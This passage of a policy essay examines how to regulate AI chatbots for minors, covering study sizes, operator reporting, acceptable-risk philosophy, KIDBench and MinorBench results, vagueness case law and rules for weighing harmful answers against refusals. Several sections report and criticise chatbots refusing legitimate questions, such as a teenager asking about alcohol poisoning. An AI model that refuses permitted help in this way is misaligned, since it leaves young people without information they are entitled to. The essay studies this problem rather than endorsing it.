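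Skeptics would want repeated studies of minors, with a comparison group, showing that a particular feature causes harm and that restricting it does more good than harm. No companion feature has met that standard. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, describes dependence and displacement as documented in some groups but "not yet quantified as population-level causal effects." Waiting for such proof is a problem because detecting rare harms requires enormous studies.

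### How large a study has to be

Suppose that in a year 1.0% of teenagers need hospital treatment for self-harm, and that a chatbot feature raises this to 1.2%. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the feature does nothing. The number of teenagers needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.010 × 0.990 + 0.012 × 0.988) ÷ 0.002² ≈ 43,000

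The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket reflects how much the results vary by chance. The last number is the square of the difference between the two rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample size.

With 43,000 teenagers in each group, the researcher would expect about 430 cases in one and 516 in the other. With 1,000 in each, the researcher would expect 10 and 12, a difference that often arises by chance. If the dropout rate were the same as in the Character.AI study, the researcher would have to enroll about 116,000 per group.

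If the annual hospitalization rate rose by 0.2 percentage points among the roughly 12 million American teenagers who use ChatGPT, about 24,000 more of them would be hospitalized each year. A trial of a few hundred people provides almost no evidence about outcomes this rare, even if a company cites it as having "found no harm."

Only the largest operators have enough young users for a randomized study of whether a protection reduces harm. They could introduce a new protection, such as pausing the chatbot overnight, for a random half of minors' accounts a few months before the rest, so that nobody loses a protection they already had. Operators can't see hospital records, so independent researchers would have to link those records to the account data with the families' consent.

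### What operators should have to report

A regulator could require these figures twice a year, separately for users under 13, 13 to 15 and 16 to 17, and for each major version of the chatbot:

1. the number of active accounts, and how the operator established the users' ages;
2. daily minutes for the median user and for the heaviest 5%, and the share of accounts in use between midnight and 5 a.m.;
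3. the share of users with a suspected crisis in an average week, by type of danger, and how many of those trained reviewers confirmed;
4. an estimate of how many crises the detector missed;
5. how often, in a random sample of confirmed crises, the chatbot gave dangerous information, asked a useful question or suggested suitable help;
6. every death, serious injury or case of abuse that someone has reported to the operator as connected with the chatbot, whether or not the operator agrees;
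7. the results of every study or experiment that measured minors' use or well-being, including any the operator abandoned.

Large operators should also pay for an independent survey that follows a random sample of minors for a year, including those who stop using the product. The researchers should ask them about loneliness, sleep, time with other people, and what they would have done without the chatbot.

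The fourth figure is the hardest to produce. Among a million teenagers, the hypothetical detector described earlier missed 100 who were in danger, so reviewers would have to check about 9,900 unflagged teenagers to find one of them. They can find more by concentrating on conversations that scored just below the detector's threshold, but they then have to adjust the estimate because those conversations don't represent all the unflagged ones.

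When an operator changes its detector, it should run the old and new versions on the same week of conversations and report both results, so that nobody mistakes a better detector for a rise in suicidal users.

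## Judging whether a chatbot is safe enough

Suppose an operator reports every figure on that list, including that its chatbot gave dangerous information in 3 of every 1,000 confirmed crises. Someone still has to decide whether that rate is low enough. Critics doubt that "safe" can be an objective standard for this decision, and several of their arguments are good.

### Measuring a risk and accepting it

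In *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), the American science policy scholar William Lowrance separated measuring risk from judging safety. Scientists can measure a risk by estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Calling something safe means judging that risk acceptable, which depends on what people value. Two people can therefore agree on the figure of 3 in 1,000 and disagree about whether the chatbot is safe. European product law likewise counts a product as safe if it presents no risk, or only minimal risks that are compatible with its use and "considered acceptable."

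The philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that safety also depends on how much people know about the risk. For example, one chatbot might give 3 harmful answers in 1,000 tests and another 3,000 in a million. The estimated rate is the same for both. But the first chatbot's true rate could be nearly three times as high, while the second's is almost certainly within a few percent of the estimate, so a parent could reasonably prefer the second.

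A pass mark is a choice about acceptable risk, as a speed limit is, but some choices are much better than others. Driving past a school at 20 miles an hour is safer than driving past it at 100, whatever the limit is. The more practical question is who sets the pass mark. Adam's Law leaves that choice to the operator at first, so a company that profits from releasing a chatbot also decides how much risk children will bear. A regulator that published a pass mark would at least have to defend it.

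### Disagreement among informed people

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) describes KIDBench, a benchmark that tests how chatbots reply to children aged 7 to 11. It has 500 questions that a child might ask, 50 in each of ten categories such as self-harm, bullying, online privacy and harmless curiosity. An AI judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the replies of 13 models from 1 to 5 on content safety, fit with the child's age, emotional support, moral guidance and boundaries. A refusal doesn't earn full marks. A good reply to "How are babies made?", for example, has to be accurate, simple and kind.

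The researchers tested how much the models needed to know about who was asking.

| What the model knew | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing about the user** | 2.74 | 3.31 | – |
| **Hints in the question, such as "my mommy"** | 3.03 | 4.43 | 0.89 |
| **That the user was aged 7 to 11** | 3.87 | 4.98 | 1.67 |

The low scores in the top row somewhat overstate the models' failures, because a reply that is too advanced for a child of 8 may be exactly right for an adult. The AI judge found this mismatch in 88% of those replies. But about 84% of replies about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance, which would be a poor answer for a user of any age.

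The researchers also translated the questions, without any hints about age, into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu. Scores in Urdu were significantly lower overall than in the other three languages, but the models differed greatly.

| Model | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | 2.79 | 2.25 | 1.99 | 1.27 |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 3.06 | 3.05 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 3.03 | 3.24 | 3.20 | 3.18 |
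| **Gemma 4 31B** | 2.82 | 3.11 | 3.41 | 3.34 |

An operator that tests only in English therefore can't tell whether its chatbot responds well to a child who writes in Urdu. Bad translation probably doesn't explain the differences between languages, since native speakers gave top marks to at least 90% of the sampled translations in each language. But nobody calibrated the scores from the AI judge, DeepSeek, against those of human experts, so some of the differences could come from how well DeepSeek reads Urdu.

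Arif and colleagues also compared countries. They kept the conversation in English and told each model that the child lived in China, India, Nigeria or Pakistan. The AI judge scored how well the reply suited local families, schools and sources of help. Every model scored highest for Nigeria, and most scored lowest for Pakistan or India. The researchers wrote each country's scoring rules from public sources, such as UNICEF, and they suggest that some countries' rules may be easier for models to follow.

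People from the same country also disagreed. For each country, three annotators compared 50 pairs of replies, one from Qwen 3.6 27B and one from KIDLlama, a model the team had trained to meet its own rubric. Pairs of annotators agreed on 62% of comparisons for China, 60% for Pakistan, 48% for India and 33% for Nigeria. One of the annotators for Nigeria preferred KIDLlama in 6% of comparisons and called most of the others ties, while the other two preferred it in about 60%. The annotators for Nigeria would have agreed about 28% of the time by chance, given how often each of them picked each option. Three people can't represent Nigeria, but their answers show that people from the same country can disagree about what is "culturally appropriate".

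AI judges also differ in how generously they score. On the same sample of replies, six other models were more generous than DeepSeek by 0.08 to 0.47 points on average, a difference that could easily change whether a chatbot passes.

Parents and teenagers worry about different things. In 2024, Yaman Yu and colleagues interviewed 13 parents and seven teenagers about generative AI and analyzed posts on Reddit. Parents worried most about data collection, misinformation and inappropriate content, while teenagers also worried about becoming addicted to a relationship with a chatbot. Cha and colleagues cite research in which parents and children had different preferences about privacy. They also describe a study in which parents and practitioners considered details such as the apparent age gap between the teenager and the AI character when judging romantic conversations, rather than condemning them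 outright.

These disagreements may be smaller than they look. Qwen averaged 4.98 out of 5 when it knew the child's age, so the annotators were probably choosing between two good replies most of the time. People who disagree about which of two kind answers suits a Nigerian family may still fully agree that a chatbot shouldn't tell a child to keep a beating secret. A standard can set firm rules where people agree and let families adjust the rest, with teenagers getting more say at 17 than at 13.

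Training can also make a chatbot follow a rubric that not everyone agrees with. In a general comparison of 90 pairs of replies, all three annotators (a parent, an expecting parent and a person without children) preferred KIDLlama to Qwen more often than not. DeepSeek's judgments shaped KIDLlama's training, so these human preferences are better evidence than KIDLlama's high automated scores.

### Children's rights to information and privacy

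A chatbot that told teenagers nothing about sex, drugs or violence at home would protect them in one sense but deny them information they have a right to. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children rights to information, privacy, protection from harm and a say in decisions that affect them. General Comment 25, issued in 2021 by the UN committee that oversees the treaty, explains how these rights apply online. It says governments should shield children from harmful material, balance content controls against children's freedom of expression and privacy, and consult children when making the rules. The United States is the only UN member that hasn't ratified the treaty, so it doesn't bind American legislators.

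The balance is hardest to strike for young people who can't turn to their parents. A gay 15-year-old whose father would throw him out if he found out may have nobody but a chatbot to ask. General Comment 25 says that children shouldn't need parental consent to use online counseling services. Mullin objects to the CHATBOT Act partly because it imposes a single federal scheme of parental control over teenagers' access to AI.

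Schoolchildren already ask chatbots things they might not ask an adult. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025), a paper by researchers at Singapore's government technology agency, draws on chat logs from classroom chatbots. One teacher told the researchers that students "feel very safe because they're just communicating with a chatbot." In the logs, they found that a student had typed, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" Refusing to answer that student would be terrible, and telling them to talk to their mother might be worse.

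Arif and colleagues examined 65 chatbot replies to questions in which a parent or other relative might be causing harm. About a quarter recommended a family member without checking that this person was safe, and only 31% clearly suggested an adult outside the situation. All 16 of the KIDLlama replies they checked named a safe alternative, such as a teacher or school nurse, so an operator can train a model to do the same.

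Research may understate how much the young people at highest risk lose when chatbots are restricted. Studies of minors usually need a parent's consent, and Cha and colleagues note that these young people are the least likely to take part. A survey of consenting families could therefore make a restriction look harmless even if it hurts young people who didn't take part.

Better answers can reduce but not remove the conflict between protection and access. A parental alert, for example, can save one child and endanger another. The treaty doesn't specify how many children a government may endanger for each one it saves, so whoever sets the rule should publish their reasons and state which groups of children it could harm.

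### Words that may be too vague to enforce

American courts can strike down a law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it however they like. They apply this test more strictly to laws that affect speech.

The leading case on children's products is NetChoice v. Bonta, a challenge to California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. The legislature passed the act unanimously in 2022 to protect children's privacy and well-being online. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued before the law took effect.

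- **2023:** A federal trial judge blocked the whole law.
- **2024:** The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, left in place the block on a duty to assess and reduce the risk that children see harmful material. It sent most of the rest back.
- **2025:** The trial judge blocked the whole law again.
- **March 2026:** The Ninth Circuit lifted most of that block but kept it for limits on the use of children's data and on manipulative design, because their wording was too vague.

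In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Smith (2026) explained the problem with two phrases in the California law. A family court can apply "the best interests of the child" because it has one child and a detailed record to consider. Under the California law, companies had to decide in advance what was in the best interests of all children who might use a product. The law also prohibited practices that a company had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being. That phrase could cover "everything from financial exploitation to sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings," and a company with millions of young users could face liability over any one of them.

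In this preliminary ruling, the court found only that NetChoice would probably win on these provisions. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, warned that the rest of the law could also stay unenforced for some time if NetChoice renewed its challenge. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* says that the legislature could remove the vague phrases and keep the substance, and that newer design codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina already omit them. But clearer wording won't prevent lawsuits. Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*, reports that NetChoice sued New York and Vermont in November. The New York case challenges the social media law under which the state proposed its error limits for age checks.

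Chatbot laws contain similar phrases. Washington's HB 2225, dated to late March in Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), restricts "excessive praise." Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* called this a subjective standard that would make compliance guesswork. The bill is more precise than the phrase alone suggests, because it covers praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" (Washington State Legislature, *ESHB 2225*). A company's records of why it made the chatbot so complimentary would therefore be evidence. According to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, operators must take reasonable measures against such techniques, which is easier than guaranteeing that no reply will ever contain excessive praise.

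Adam's Law addresses some of the Ninth Circuit's objections. Because it uses a "reasonable child" test, liability for emotional harm doesn't depend on how the most sensitive of a million users reacts. It also lets operators protect every user as a minor, as does the design code's age rule, which the court declined to block on the record before it. The risk assessment is more vulnerable to challenge, because an operator could compare it to the assessment duty that the court blocked in 2024. California could answer that an operator would be assessing its own product's replies, not other people's posts.

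New York's undefined bans on "flattery" and "personal opinions" look more vulnerable than the wording in Washington or California.

A precisely worded rule can still restrict speech. On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block California's limits on addictive feeds. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Davila called a personalized feed "merely a mirror" of users' interests, but accepted that a decision to remove self-harm content expresses a value. Another federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against designs that could "cause" suicide, eating disorders or addiction, ruling that it restricted speech based on content, according to MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules*. By this reasoning, a rule against late-night notifications should be easier to defend in court than a rule about which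 opinions a chatbot may express. No appeals court has yet decided how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies.

Johnson (2026), who filed a brief supporting California in the design code case, is relatively optimistic despite NetChoice's victories. In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, she points out that the court has rejected most of NetChoice's challenges to two California laws.

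Regulators can test whether a rule is too vague before they publish it. They could give 200 sample chatbot replies to a few dozen parents, teachers and engineers and ask which ones contain "excessive praise." If people mostly agree, operators can learn the rule from the examples. If they don't, regulators should rewrite the rule.

### The same model in different settings

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that safety is not a property of a model. Whether a reply is harmful often depends on facts outside the conversation. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the user will send it to customers or to victims of a scam.

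MinorBench illustrates how much the setting matters. Khoo and colleagues sent 299 questions unsuitable for children to six models, each with four different system prompts, and counted every refusal as a success. These were GPT-4o mini's results on the 50 questions about alcohol, drugs and tobacco:

| Instructions to the model | Refused |
|---|---|
| **Be a teaching assistant for children** | 0% |
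| **Help 12-year-olds with math, step by step** | 66% |
| **The same, and answer nothing irrelevant** | 100% |
| **The same, and keep replies safe and appropriate for a 12-year-old** | 100% |

In the third row, the model was a math tutor that wouldn't discuss anything else, and it was no better at handling questions about alcohol than in the first row. It would presumably have refused a question about football too. That may be fine for a classroom tool if it tells the student where to ask instead, but it would be a bad way for a general assistant to treat a worried teenager late at night.

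Across all the questions, adding the instruction about safe and appropriate replies made all six models refuse less often. MinorBench counts this as a decline in safety. Some of the extra answers may have been dangerous, but others may have been gentle explanations suited to a 12-year-old, and a score based on refusals can't distinguish them. The models date from early 2025 and newer ones behave differently, but this flaw in the scoring doesn't depend on the models' age.

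The model still matters. A version of DeepSeek's R1 never refused more than 22% of the questions, whatever instructions it was given, so a school couldn't have made it a strict tutor with a system prompt alone. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports judging a finished product for a stated group of users. That judgment is still possible, just as a regulator can approve a medicine that is safe only at certain doses.

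### What reasonable people and courts can already decide

Some conduct is unsafe by any reasonable standard, which is the best answer to all of these objections. A chatbot must not encourage a suicidal child to die, engage in sexual role-play with a 12-year-old or help an adult groom a child. Parents agree on this even when they disagree about bedtimes, religion and contraception. When California defended its design code, it gave the example of using a child's data to connect her with an abuser. The Ninth Circuit objected that this was an extreme case and that the hard questions were about sleep loss and hurt feelings. A law that named the extreme cases would avoid much of that difficulty.

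Courts also judge product safety without a numerical definition. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the danger was, and the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design.

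Many other states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. Suppose a companion chatbot stays in character when a user mentions a suicide plan. A plaintiff could show that a rival's chatbot breaks character at that point, that the change costs little and that the rival's users don't mind. The jury could then find the first design unreasonable without having to decide how much risk is acceptable in general.

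If a court decides that a chatbot is a service, these product tests may not apply, but the operator still owes reasonable care under ordinary negligence law. In a 1947 opinion, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula, under which a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity. If a filter costs $100,000 a year and would prevent one injury a year that a jury values at $2 million, leaving it out is negligent.

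Courts apply these tests, like any duty of care, only after a child has been hurt, and another jury may judge the same design differently. An operator needs a rule it can apply before releasing a chatbot.

### Four rules for deciding

A 15-year-old might ask a chatbot, "What happens if someone drinks too much at a party?" Cha and colleagues say that MinorBench treats a question like this as inappropriate. They disagree, because there is nothing wrong with a young person asking it. The teenager may be curious, planning to drink, or with a friend who won't wake up.

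The chatbot could refuse to answer. It could instead explain the signs of alcohol poisoning (the person can't be woken, breathes slowly or irregularly, or turns cold and bluish), say to call emergency services and stay with the person, and ask whether this is happening now. Or it could do all that and also advise people who drink to eat first and alternate alcohol with water. Some adults would consider this last advice ordinary harm reduction, and others would consider it encouragement. MinorBench includes similar advice, given to a child who wants to drink more at one go, as an example of an undesirable response. The January version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have banned replies that "facilitate" unlawful alcohol use, which includes nearly all drinking by a 15-year-old.

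**No worse than the nearest comparator.** The regulator compares the chatbot's answer with what the teenager would otherwise have used. A web search would probably lead to a hospital's page on alcohol poisoning, so a refusal leaves the teenager worse off and fails. Both of the fuller answers pass, because health websites offer the same information. This rule is easy to apply and stops regulators from demanding perfection only of new products. But the result depends on the comparator, and almost any chatbot would pass if it were compared with a careless friend at the party.

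**Benefits exceed harms.** The regulator estimates how many lives the answer might save and how much extra drinking it might cause. Explaining the danger signs passes easily, since it could save a life and gives nobody a reason to drink. The advice about food and water passes only if it prevents more harm by making drinking safer than it causes by making drinking more common, and nobody has measured that for chatbots. Comparing totals can also hide who gains and who loses. The rule would approve a chatbot that badly hurt one teenager if the benefit of helping 10,000 others with homework were large enough.

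Under a standard of **reasonable care and a feasible safer design**, the regulator asks whether the operator could have made the chatbot safer at a tolerable cost. For example, a chatbot that explains the danger signs but doesn't ask whether anyone is in trouble could be made safer by adding that question. This standard rises as technology improves, because each safer product makes its rivals' failures harder to excuse. But it is lenient toward refusals, because American law generally doesn't require people to rescue strangers. A company whose chatbot said "I can't help with that" would probably be safer in court than one whose chatbot made a mistake in its answer, so an operator guided only by liability will make its chatbot refuse too often.

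Under **fixed minimums with published trade-offs**, the regulator sets limits that apply regardless of any benefit from breaking them, such as never encouraging a child to drink and always giving emergency advice when someone may be unconscious. It also caps needless refusals. For everything else, it publishes how it weighed the trade-offs. Refusing to answer the party question fails this standard, listing the danger signs passes, and the regulator must state publicly whether a chatbot may mention food and water. The drawbacks are that fixed limits go out of date and operators may do only what the limits require.

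| Rule | Refusal | Danger signs and emergency advice | The same, plus advice on food and water |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No worse than a web search** | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| **Benefits exceed harms** | Fails | Passes | Uncertain |
| **Reasonable care** | Probably passes | Passes | Depends on expert opinion |
| **Fixed minimums** | Fails | Passes | Depends on the published choice |

The middle answer passes all four rules, so people can agree on it for different reasons. Fixed minimums are the best foundation for a standard because an operator can test against them before release. The reasonable care rule should also apply, to catch designs that the regulator didn't foresee. The comparator is useful mainly as a check on the minimums. If a proposed limit would make a chatbot less helpful than a web search, the regulator should have a good reason for it.

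### Weighing harmful answers against needless refusals

Suppose a regulator has to compare two chatbots. In every 1,000 chats, product A gives 2 harmful answers and 20 needless refusals, while product B gives 5 harmful answers and 4 needless refusals. A is more cautious but less helpful than B.

Let *w* be the number of needless refusals that would be as bad as one harmful answer. The total cost of A is then 2*w* + 20, and the total cost of B is 5*w* + 4. A is better when

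2*w* + 20 < 5*w* + 4, or *w* > 16 ÷ 3 ≈ 5.3

Choosing A avoids 3 harmful answers but adds 16 refusals, so it is the better choice only if one harmful answer is worse than about 5.3 refusals.

The calculation can show when a disagreement about *w* doesn't affect the choice, although it can't determine what *w* should be. If a parent thinks a harmful answer is as bad as 100 refusals and a pediatrician thinks it is as bad as 10, both should choose A. Their disagreement would matter only if one of them set *w* below 5.3.

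The right weight also depends on the subject and the user. A harmful answer that contains a suicide method is worse than thousands of refusals to discuss a horror film, while one that contains a swear word may be less harmful than a single refusal. A refusal also does more harm when the teenager has nobody else to ask. If each refusal harmed such teenagers twice as much, A would be the better product for them only if a harmful answer were worse than about 10.7 ordinary refusals. A regulator should therefore repeat this calculation for each kind of risk, and ask teenagers as well as adults about the weights.

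There may be too few test chats to support the comparison. If the figures came from 1,000 chats with each product, the difference in refusals would be reliable, but the difference in harmful answers could easily be due to chance. Two equally dangerous products would produce a split at least as uneven as 2 and 5 harmful answers about 45% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, testers would need about 6,100 chats with each product.

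The four rules treat these products differently. Suppose the nearest comparator gives 4 harmful answers and 10 needless refusals. Each product is then better than the comparator in one respect and worse in the other, so the comparator rule needs the weight *w* to give an answer, as does weighing benefits against harms. Under reasonable care, the regulator would ask whether either company could easily improve its product. If A could cut its refusals from 20 to 8 by asking a question before refusing, without giving more harmful answers, its present design is hard to defend even if it beats B. If the fixed minimum standards allow at most 3 harmful answers and 10 needless refusals, both products fail. This may be the most useful result, because a regulator that only ranks products will always pick a winner, even when neither is safe enough.

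### What a "safe for kids" label may claim

No test can support an unqualified claim that a chatbot is "safe for kids." The claim implies that the chatbot suits every child, in every language and for every use, and that someone has decided for everyone how much risk is acceptable. The FTC similarly advises companies, in its guides on environmental marketing, not to call a product "eco-friendly" without qualification, because buyers read far more into the phrase than a company can usually prove.

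A label can honestly report what testers did and found. For example:

> We tested the October 2026 version of the chatbot for ages 13 to 15, in English, in the United States, with teen settings on. In 3,000 independent test conversations about suicide, the chatbot never encouraged it, so the true rate in similar conversations is probably below 1 in 1,000. It refused 12 of 1,000 harmless health questions. We did not test use over several weeks. The operator paid for the tests and did not see the questions in advance.

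Parents need to know each of these details because each one limits the claim. KIDBench's results in Urdu show why the label should name the language. The label should also give the age range, because KIDBench covers ages 7 to 11 and a good score on it is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe for a 15-year-old. It should include the refusal rate because a parent might otherwise choose a chatbot that passed by refusing to answer. Few parents will read all of this in an app store, so the short version on the front could be "Tested for ages 13 to 15," with a link to the rest.

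The label should also link to the minimums the chatbot met, the body that set them and the weights that body used. A parent who thinks the minimums allow too many harmful answers, or a teenager who thinks they allow too many refusals, could then object to a specific number. When the operator changes the model, the memory or the teen settings, the label should lapse until someone repeats the tests.
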